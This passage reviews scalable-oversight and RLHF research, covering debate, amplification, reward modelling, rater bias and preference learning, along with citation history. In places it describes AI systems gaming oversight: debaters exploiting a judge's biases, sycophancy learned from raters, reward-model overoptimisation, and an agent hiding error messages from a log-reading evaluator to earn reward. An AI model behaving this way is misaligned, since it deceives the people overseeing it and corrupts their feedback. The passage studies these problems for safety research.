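This means there is some x that H will accept whatever the opponent replies. With enough rounds, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the report gives a false total weight for the bridge's 1,024 parts. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves, at least one of which must also be false, and picks a false one to divide again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one part, whose weight the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers.

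The theorem applies to a judge that never makes a mistake at its own simple task. For human judges, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a test using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time, and debate raised this to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. In these tests, the lying debater had to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy after debate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels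 and 59.7 per cent with four.

The remaining errors show how debaters can exploit a judge. The judge's errors were spread fairly widely across the digits when the pixels were random, but successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater defending a 5 could not point to the dark patch that would have ruled out an 8. The liar could not misreport any pixel, but it still won on about one image in nine by choosing which pixels to show.

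They also played a version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and each debater could reveal one pixel. They found lying extremely difficult, but ran no formal experiment.

The 2018 version of the theory assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption with rules under which an honest debater can always win in a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. Unlike the original rules, these also work for AI systems that behave partly at random.

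### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) sets out a research agenda, mostly from DeepMind, based on reward models. A person gives feedback on an AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the AI learns to earn a high score from the reward model. These steps happen at the same time, so the person can correct the reward model when the AI finds a way to exploit it.

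For work that people cannot judge, Leike and colleagues propose repeating the procedure:

1. Train an agent A₁, using a person's unaided feedback, on a task narrow enough for her to judge, such as listing the assumptions in an engineering report.
2. Let her use A₁ while she gives feedback to A₂, which learns a broader task, such as checking whether those assumptions are realistic.
3. Continue in the same way, with each agent helping her to evaluate the next, until she can judge an agent that writes whole reports.

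Leike and colleagues' own example is an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Earlier agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, so the person does not have to read every draft. Her evaluation has to cover every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. The crowd sizes in the bridge reports, for example, may be badly wrong if no helper checks them. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

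The agenda explicitly assumes that evaluating results is easier than producing the right behaviour for many of the tasks that matter, and that an AI can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. To support the second assumption, Leike and colleagues observe that most people learn what others intend, and that machine learning systems have learned fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs, when given enough labelled examples.

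The series gives a reason to doubt the comparison with cats and dogs, since nobody labels which of a person's judgements are mistakes. Leike and colleagues use the person's feedback as the label, so their method is only as good as that feedback. They recognise part of this difficulty, noting that people are generally poor at training AI with numerical rewards and that the rewards people give depend on the AI's current behaviour. An algorithm could learn to interpret such habits, but it would first need to be able to interpret some feedback. Leike and colleagues suggest starting with familiar kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and building up from there.

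### The errors of an assisted judge

Each method therefore includes an assumption about when to trust people, which is a mistake model in the series' sense.

| Method | What it assumes about people | An error that could defeat it in the footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person with several AI helpers can do better than one helper, and combines their answers in a way that reflects what she wants | The councillor never thinks to ask about festival crowds |
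| Debate | It is harder to lie to a person than to expose the lie | She already believes the bridge is safe and dismisses a correct objection |
| Recursive reward modelling | She can judge results more easily than produce them, and earlier agents help her to judge well | An early helper learns from her to ignore crowd sizes, and she later relies on it |

These assumptions are much less demanding than a complete account of human irrationality. No one has to predict the councillor's particular mistakes, as long as help makes them rarer. Help is most likely to correct errors that come from a lack of time, memory or knowledge. It may do little for somebody like Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, if he is in denial about his health and rejects whatever his helpers tell him.

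Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem, belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, selecting better ones, changing their instructions, or training them. Several judges help only if they make different mistakes. If three councillors are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 78 per cent of the time, but voting will not help if all three trust the same mistaken engineer. Irving and colleagues also expect the best debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which is good only if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify.

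Errors can also build up from one round of training to the next. If each new agent in a recursive scheme preserves 98 per cent of the correct judgements and never fixes a wrong one, only about 82 per cent will still be correct after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues leave open whether real errors would accumulate like this, or whether agents trained to look for mistakes could keep them small.

One clear advantage of scalable oversight over learning a mistake model from behaviour is that researchers can test parts of it. Irving and colleagues propose giving debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that the experimenters know the right answer and can count how often the judge finds it. Experimenters cannot do this for a question about what someone ought to value, because nobody knows the right answer. Irving and colleagues say that a reader could accept debate about cats and dogs and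 still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

### What the dates and citations show

The debate paper came out in May 2018 and the amplification paper in October, before Shah announced the series on 5 November, so the series cannot have prompted either line of work. The papers resemble the series because Christiano co-wrote both papers and had also written two of the essays that Shah reposted. The Alignment Forum launched with sets of posts on amplification and value learning, so its readers could read about the problem of human error and a proposed answer in the same few weeks.

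The reward modelling agenda is a closer case because it appeared on 19 November 2018, eight days after part one of the series was complete. The essays had very little time to shape such a long paper, and it cites none of them. Leike and colleagues do cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, for the claim that inverse reinforcement learning "in full generality" becomes impossible to solve. They also cite earlier work by Evans and colleagues on relaxing the assumption that people are rational. They thank Christiano and Evans in the acknowledgements, but not Shah or Armstrong. They were willing to cite informal writing, including the work on embedded agency that the forum was publishing alongside the series, though they cited the copy on MIRI's website.

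Their approach agrees with the series in aiming to let a user communicate her intentions for the task at hand, rather than trying to learn everything she cares about. This is close to what Shah called narrow value learning. But they also separate learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it, much the same division that Shah was arguing against that autumn.

Leike and colleagues also hope that a "correct" reward function would remove a whole class of safety problems at once. To show that such a function exists, they imagine one that rewards an AI only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. Shah used nearly the same construction in part two to fit a utility function to any behaviour. This version is just as uninformative, because whoever writes down the acceptable histories must already know what acceptable behaviour is. They accept that a reward model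 might be unable to learn the function in practice.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

An assisted judge will still be wrong about some of what she sees, so it would help to interpret her feedback in light of what she believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when this is possible. They begin with an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could have inferred that they liked grasping.

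Lang and Forré describe an AI's behaviour by its features, and assume that a person's evaluation is a weighted sum:

feedback = Σ (how far she believes a feature is present) × (how much she values it)

true value = Σ (how far the feature is really present) × (how much she values it)

Suppose the councillor scores two reports. She believes the first is clearly written and has sound calculations, and gives it 11. She believes the second is clearly written but has faulty calculations, and gives it 1. So clear writing must be worth 1 to her, and sound calculations 10. If the first report's calculations are actually faulty, its true value to her is 1, but an ordinary reward model that reads the whole report would learn to give it 11.

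This works only because she recognised the fault in one of the reports. If she believed that every report had sound calculations, each clear one would score 11, and no one could tell how much of the score was for the calculations. Lang and Forré prove that her feedback determines the true values if her beliefs across everything she sees vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. She can be wrong about many reports, but she has to notice each kind of fault some of the time.

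Lang and Forré's basic result assumes that the system has a correct model of everything about how a person produces her feedback except her values. This is the "known planner" assumption of the identifiability theorems, applied to a person's beliefs about an AI's behaviour. Since nobody could specify her beliefs exactly, they also prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity.

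They suggest building one from a large AI model, whose internal representations would supply the features. A second version of the AI would stand in for the evaluator and should miss whatever she would miss. Researchers might get this version by prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable copy saved earlier in training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it. If the stand-in detected a fault that the councillor had overlooked, the system would attribute her approval to something else, and might infer that she did not mind the fault.

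This is the closest that recent oversight research comes to the central problem of the series, but the citations do not connect the two. Lang and Forré cite the 2018 papers on amplification, debate and reward modelling, and a 2021 paper by Shah and colleagues on AI assistance, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem or Christiano's essay on goal inference. They hope that researchers will combine their method with AI assistance for evaluators. The two fit together, because assistance reduces an evaluator's errors and a model of her beliefs could correct some of those that remain.

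### Oversight research up to 2026

Shah is the lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which covers scalable oversight under the name "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people evaluate AI. The paper cites Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on debate. Shah's role as lead author is consistent with the preference for direct supervision he expressed in early 2019, but it does not show that the series persuaded his co-authors.

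Experiments have given assisted judgement some support. In their review, Lang and Forré report that AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. They also report that debate helped with reading comprehension, the task used in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and that training debaters to be more persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth. But they also cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people who lacked the time or skill to check answers and computer programs into overrating the models' performance. The evaluators in that study were unaided, so it supports the need for assistance more than it suggests that assistance will fail.

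Recent theoretical work builds on the 2018 debate paper. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies debate to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Both cite a progress report on debate that Beth Barnes and Christiano published on the Alignment Forum in 2020, so debate researchers were reading the forum. But these citations concern debate itself, and the first seven references in the second paper include none of the essays in the series. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites all three of the 2018 proposals.

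The reason researchers give for needing oversight has also changed. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues argued for it partly on the grounds that a model of human thought is impossible to identify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a simpler reason, that some tasks are becoming too complicated for people to judge directly, and Lang and Forré similarly cite the growing gap between AI and its evaluators. Someone could accept this reason without having heard of the series or Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

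*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) is about human error. Language models write its debates, and their instructions separate content from style. A content plan fixes the evidence and conclusion of each turn, and a style plan governs how the debater connects and presents them without changing the evidence or the degree of certainty. Researchers can therefore vary a debater's style while keeping its case the same. If a judge's verdict changes with the style, the judge is responding to something other than the evidence, and training debaters to win would teach them to exploit this.

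## What papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback took up

The companies that built the first language-model assistants started with work that raters could mostly judge unaided, unlike the work scalable oversight is meant for. They usually used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI against a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. The series advised readers to ask what any such method assumes about human error. Standard RLHF assumes that raters make mistakes at random.

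### How the procedure works

Researchers had been training simple systems on human ratings for years when Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot whose body is very unlike a human's. People chose the better of two video clips, each one or two seconds long. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which the researchers made in less than an hour.

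Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
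3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. Nobody rated the answers in this step.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3's.

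Developers usually subtract a penalty in the third step if the model strays too far from where it started. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts using the score

r(x, y) − c × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the starting model. c sets the size of the penalty and was 0.05 in their main experiments. The penalty keeps the answers similar to the ones the reward model has learned to judge.

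### The mistake model inside the reward model

To turn comparisons into scores, these papers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two answers, with β fixed at 1, and is therefore a mistake model in the series' sense. Because it always makes the better answer the more likely choice, it cannot represent an error that most raters share.

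Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is obviously better. They also noted that their formula treats people as indifferent to when something good happens in a clip, and that inferring how much people discount later events would be a reasonable alternative. Neither the allowance for random answers nor the discounting accounts for raters who are usually wrong.

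Suppose raters see two answers to a question. One is correct but hesitant, the other is wrong but confident, and they prefer the wrong one 60 per cent of the time. The scores that fit these choices best satisfy σ(gap) = 0.6, so

gap = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

in favour of the wrong answer. After 100 comparisons the standard error of this estimate is about 0.20, so the ranking is still somewhat doubtful. After 10,000 it is about 0.02, and the system is almost certain of the wrong ranking. Taking a majority vote of three independent raters would make the wrong answer win 65 per cent of the time. The allowance for random answers also makes things slightly worse. It discards five percentage points from each side as noise, which leaves 55 to 35 and raises the gap to 0.45.

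Training then exaggerates the preference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the ideal result of training with the penalty described above:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / c)

With c at 0.05, a gap of ln 1.5 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If the starting model gave the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time and the right one otherwise, the ideal trained model would give the wrong answer about 97 per cent of the time. Real training may not reach that ideal. Ziegler and colleagues found that their models were still significantly short of it after two million samples, though more training largely closed the difference.

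The developer cannot tell from the votes alone what caused the 60–40 split.

| What lies behind the split | What the developer would want |
|---|---|
| The confident answer is slightly better, and raters sometimes slip | Favour the confident answer |
| The confident answer is wrong, and its tone misleads many raters | Favour the hesitant answer |
| Most raters want a firm answer, and the rest want the caveats | Suit the answer to the person |
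| The confident answer hides a flaw that raters have no way to see | Expose the flaw |

The fitted gap is 0.41 in favour of the confident answer in every row. Recording who cast each vote might reveal the third case, but more votes of the same kind would not separate the other three. RLHF researchers met the problems in the last three rows in practice and usually described them as poor data quality.

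### Raters who share a bias

The clearest early example is Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 comparisons for each task. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84 per cent of the articles and 96 per cent of the posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 98 per cent of the time for articles and 71 per cent of the time for posts.

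Copying made the summaries more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues found that 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. They had instructed raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. They thought this could explain why the model copied, but not why raters liked its summaries so much more than those written by people. They suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, and concluded that the raters had been judging something different from the quality the researchers had in mind.

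If the raters had made only random errors, they should have agreed with the researchers about as often as with one another. On the Reddit task, where raters chose the best of four summaries, the appendix reports that two raters agreed 46 per cent of the time, a rater and a researcher 38 per cent, and two researchers 61 per cent. This suggests that the raters shared a bias, but the evidence is weak because the 38 per cent figure has a margin of error of five points and the main text puts agreement between raters and researchers at 46 per cent.

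Ziegler and colleagues also warned against testing a model with the same raters who trained it. A good result shows that the model satisfies those raters, but the raters may not be judging what the researchers care about, and training encourages the model to exploit any quirks in their judgments. This is very close to the series' concern about false mistake models, though Ziegler and colleagues do not describe it that way.

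Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing raters more closely. New raters had to pass a paid training stage. Before each comparison, raters read the summaries without seeing the original post and wrote down what they took each one to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They could discuss difficult cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. In one set of comparisons, raters then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent.

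These raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for summary length, the raters still preferred the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter version of the first model about 65 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence than the 96 per cent in the earlier study, because the raters' choices now matched the researchers' judgement. They also support Shah's suggestion that an AI trained on people's judgements could outperform their own efforts, at least on a task where they judge well.

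Stiennon and colleagues managed their raters closely, but this did not show that the raters' judgements were right. The researchers defined a good summary by their own judgement, so their checks would miss any bias they shared with the raters.

The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When raters edited summaries to make them better and shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. Stronger optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries at first and then made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

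Fresh comparisons can correct errors of this kind. Christiano and colleagues found that a system trained only on early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback throughout training. Shah later closed the series with the similar point that an AI needs a continuing supply of information from people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues tried updating their models every week with new comparisons. But new comparisons will still contain any bias shared by the people who make them.

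Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, can arise when raters prefer answers that agree with them even when they are mistaken, because the reward model then learns to reward agreement. The way developers collect comparisons may hide this. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, usually asked people to choose the "most helpful and honest" of two replies. A rater who does not know that a reply is false can only judge whether it *seems* honest, and a single choice does not separate honesty from helpfulness.

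Askell and colleagues recognized that honesty might need a different kind of training. They wanted a model to be right 80 per cent of the time when it claimed to be 80 per cent confident, and thought some of this training might be possible without human judges. Such training would help with confident wrong answers, but only on questions where developers have another way to find the truth.

The 2026 paper *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* addresses shared bias more directly. It lets β vary between responses so that suspect comparisons have less influence on the reward model. Lowering β cannot reverse a ranking by itself, because the fitted gap in the example would be ln 1.5 / β, which favours the wrong answer for every positive β.

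### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model also treats disagreement among raters as noise. If six raters in ten firmly prefer one answer and four firmly prefer the other, the fitted scores are the same as if every rater were unsure. Training on these scores then mostly satisfies the majority.

It matters whether the minority is mistaken or wants something else. Some of Stiennon and colleagues' figures suggest that mistakes were common in their task. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to 80 per cent on the easiest, but rose to about 95 per cent on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice what they had missed, though people also give way to one another when they talk. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, as one would expect if many of the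 errors were independent.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking less ambiguous questions. A rater choosing the best of four flawed summaries must decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage, and two careful people may weigh them differently. If a rater instead describes a problem with a summary, another is more likely to agree that it exists. Bai and colleagues took a step in this direction by having workers compare replies for helpfulness in one dataset and for harmlessness in another, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains. For the harmlessness data, the workers deliberately wrote prompts likely to provoke harmful replies.

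Neither approach determines whose preferences should count. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests the model had not just learned one group's habits. But they called this experiment preliminary and said they did not yet know how well the models worked for broader groups or on questions where people disagree about the right behaviour.

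### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A careful rater with no biases can still reward the wrong thing if an AI controls what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) includes an example in which an AI agent installs software and a person evaluates the agent from the log. The agent can add an instruction that hides error messages. If part of the log is empty, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried something, failed, and hidden the error.

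The paper describes the evaluator by the probabilities she gives to these possibilities. She considers only histories that would have produced exactly the log she sees. The probability she gives to a hidden error is a parameter of the model. For simplicity, the example uses the same value whether the whole log is empty or only the part after a successful driver installation, though the paper notes that a real person might be more suspicious in one case than the other.

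Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to her and stopping without trying is worth 0. If she sees an error message, she gives the agent −5. If the log is empty and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid an error, she gives the agent 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. The agent gains 4.5 points by hiding a failure, without making the computer work any better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one about 99 per cent of the time.

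She could assume that every empty log hides an error. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding errors, but it would also lose 5 points when it had sensibly stopped. The fair score depends on how often the agent hides errors, and this changes during training. If the first agents rarely hid anything, an estimate of 10 per cent, which gives a score of −0.5, might have been accurate. Once training has rewarded hiding, 80 per cent of empty logs might hide an error, and the fair score would be −4. If she keeps giving −0.5, the agent has no reason to stop hiding them.

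An ordinary reward model would infer that the evaluator does not mind hidden failures, because it does not account for her belief that none occurred. Steinhardt and Evans's café example illustrates the same mistake, and Lang and Forré later proposed modeling evaluators' beliefs to avoid it.

### What the papers aimed at and whom they cited

The problem the series raised therefore kept recurring in RLHF research, but the main papers that developed the method between 2017 and early 2022 do not present the problem as the series did. The table lists each paper's aim and the alignment research it draws on.

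| Paper | Year | Stated target | Cites the series or Armstrong and Mindermann? | Related alignment research it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | Behaviour that a person prefers, and "complex human values" in the long run | No, it came out before both | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | A reward that human judgement defines | No | Amplification, debate and reward modelling |
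| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | The designer's intentions and preferences | No | Amplification and reward modelling |
| Askell and colleagues | 2021 | An assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless | No | Amplification, debate and corrigibility |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | What the user intends | Not in its introduction or review of earlier work | Reward modelling |

The first three papers cite no forum posts. Ouyang and colleagues took their goal of training models to act on the user's intentions from Leike and colleagues, whose research agenda had cited Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

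Askell and colleagues cite work by all four researchers whose essays Shah reposted in part one, but none of the four essays. They cite Christiano's work on RLHF and amplification, a 2015 paper on corrigibility that Armstrong co-wrote, a set of ethical questions that Steinhardt helped create, and a test of truthfulness that Evans helped create.

The 2018 amplification paper is the closest connection between the series and the papers on human feedback. It contains Christiano's argument that nobody can identify a model of human error from behaviour, but Ziegler et al., Stiennon et al. and Askell et al. all cite the paper for its proposed solution. Stiennon et al., for instance, say that AI systems could help people evaluate work that is hard to judge, and do not mention why a model of human error would be hard to learn.

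A May 2022 Alignment Forum post called *RLHF* links to *What is ambitious value learning?*, so at least one person writing about the method there thought the essay relevant. A later critical survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), may also have drawn on the series. Its contributors include Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Lindner, who had both worked with Shah on inferring preferences from the state of the world, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work on inverse reward design had shaped Shah's thinking. These connections make it likely that some of the group knew the series' arguments, but they are not evidence that the survey used them.

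### Why the argument is missing

Publication norms are a weak explanation. They might discourage someone from citing a forum essay, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem appeared in a paper at a leading conference. These researchers did cite informal sources. Stiennon and colleagues cite a report on OpenAI's blog, and Askell and colleagues cite an online encyclopedia and a page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

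It is even less plausible that the teams didn't know the argument. Christiano co-wrote four of the five papers in the table and had written the essay on goal inference that the series reposted. Leike co-wrote the first and last papers. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the amplification paper with Christiano, also co-wrote the fourth. Each team therefore had at least one member who knew the argument well or would soon publish it. The teams may still have thought too little about it, but they probably didn't omit it by accident.

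The series argued that nobody can recover a complete account of human values from behaviour without knowing how people err. Ouyang and colleagues say they are training a model on the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not on any broader notion of "human values". This narrower aim makes a rater's considered choice much closer to being the target itself. A developer can also check raters' choices for mistakes by comparing them with her own, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Ambitious value learning offers no such check, because nobody has a list of people's true values.

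An accident at OpenAI shows how much easier it is to notice mistakes in a narrow task. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write cheerful text, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that observers cannot tell a reward function from its opposite by behaviour alone. In this case the researchers could have noticed the mistake just by reading the output, but they were asleep and did not see it until training had finished.

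The explanation fits Askell and colleagues less well, because they wanted an assistant "aligned with human values". They recognised part of the difficulty in an appendix, where they left open whether an AI should serve people's preferences, their idealised preferences or their wellbeing, and hoped that researchers could make progress without being certain of the answer. Idealised preferences are roughly what people would want if they made no mistakes, so serving them would again require a mistake model.

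Askell and colleagues also explain why they did not start with such questions. They thought much earlier alignment research was speculative, or limited to specialised systems and small parts of the problem, and that capable language models now made it possible to work on alignment directly. If the simple approach failed, they expected to learn which problems were hardest. This was a reasonable way to find errors that raters could recognise, but less likely to reveal errors that raters shared.

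The narrower aim and the hope that scalable oversight would deal with harder cases are therefore the best explanation for the papers up to 2022. That explanation becomes less convincing as people ask assistants for help with medicine, law or large computer programs. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together wants the true answer. If a rater doesn't know that answer, the rater's preference is only indirect evidence of what the person wants, and using it well requires some idea of when raters are likely to be wrong.

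## Agendas that still aimed at human values

The teams that developed RLHF mostly settled for the considered choices of a known group of raters. Other researchers kept looking for a way to give AI systems human values. Some of them linked to the first essay in the series, so they had certainly come across it.

### Who linked to the first essay

In March 2025, GreaterWrong's copy of *What is ambitious value learning?* listed 54 links to the essay. They came from 40 different posts and 12 comments, since one post was listed twice and another was listed at two addresses.

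| Year | Posts by Shah | Posts by others | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2021 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 12 |

Shah stopped linking to the essay at the end of 2020, but 16 of the 23 posts by other people that link to it came later. Still, 23 posts in more than five years is not many for a busy forum.

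Judging by their titles, nine of the 23 works are about what an AI should aim at. These are the most likely to adopt or revise the distinction between ambitious and narrow value learning. They include *The Value Definition Problem* (2019), *Potential alignment targets for a sovereign superintelligent AI* (2023) and Herd's 2024 post on instruction-following. Another eight review, compare or teach approaches to alignment. The other six are mainly about something else, such as whether AI safety is still neglected, and probably mention the essay in passing.

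Two of the nine belong to Steven Byrnes's 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, about AI that learns and forms motives roughly as a brain does. Byrnes compares two paths. In "Controlled AGI", designers decide what the AI should want and try to make it want that. In "Social-instinct AGI", they build in something like the innate drives behind human sympathy and friendship, and the AI's values develop from there. Ambitious value learning fits the first path, as one possible answer to what the AI should want. The second path doesn't require anyone to infer a utility function from behaviour, so a wrong model of human mistakes would matter less. But designers would have to know which drives make people decent, and people with ordinary human instincts don't always turn out well.

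The list covers only one of the eighteen essays, and it leaves out academic papers and anyone who used the vocabulary without linking to its source. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites three of the essays as Alignment Forum posts but is not on the list. Armstrong's main attempt to get around his own theorem is also missing.

### Armstrong's normative assumptions

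Armstrong and Shah drew different conclusions from the theorem. Armstrong thought that if researchers cannot infer values from behaviour without normative assumptions, they should choose some reasonable ones and build on them. In June 2019 he published an agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function.

Armstrong's agenda starts from partial preferences, which come from comparing imagined situations that differ in only a few respects. People often make such comparisons, for example between an afternoon with cake and the same afternoon without it. Armstrong's main assumption is that if a person's own mental model marks one situation as better, that judgement counts as a preference. This rules out the reading in which the person always does the opposite of what they want, because the evidence includes how they rate the cake as well as whether they eat it. However, nobody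 knows how to reliably find these comparisons in a person's thinking and work out what their mental symbols refer to.

Partial preferences conflict with one another, use different scales and don't cover most situations. The synthesis extends them to new situations, puts them on a common scale and adds them up with weights. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can change the weights. Suppose eating cake scores +4 because a woman enjoys it and −3 because she wants to be healthy. The total is +1, so an AI would bring her cake. If she also wishes she cared less about treats, and this halves the weight of her enjoyment, the total is −1 and the AI would help her avoid cake. She could also have a meta-preference about the synthesis itself, such as wanting it to leave some of her inconsistencies alone.

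Armstrong did not expect to find one true utility function, since many steps in constructing one involve arbitrary choices. He hoped that any reasonable set of choices would produce a utility function that a very capable AI could maximise without causing a disaster.

Shah reviewed the agenda in his newsletter that year. He liked its directness but was sceptical of imposing so much structure by hand, since machine learning has usually done best with general methods and a lot of computation. This objection has limited force, because the theorem means that somebody has to impose some structure. His deeper disagreement was that he thought finding a utility function an AI could safely maximise was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, which is the position he had reached at the end of the series.

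The programme does not seem to have produced a system that could carry out the synthesis for a real person. In 2022 Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how an AI should extend a concept it has learned from limited examples to unfamiliar situations. This is a more tractable part of the original problem. He also co-wrote a workshop paper that year calling for research on how preferences change. Two of his co-authors, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, later helped write *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. That paper lists a 2019 work by Armstrong among attempts to learn "the correct utility function to maximize", although Armstrong had aimed only for an adequate one.

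### Assistance games

Stuart Russell's group at CHAI also kept a reward function, but made the AI uncertain about what it was. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the resulting framework, called an assistance game. A human H and an assistant R act in the same environment, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). This depends on the state s, on both players' actions, and on θ, which represents the human's goal. Only the human knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and sees what the human does. Together the two players try to maximise

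J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

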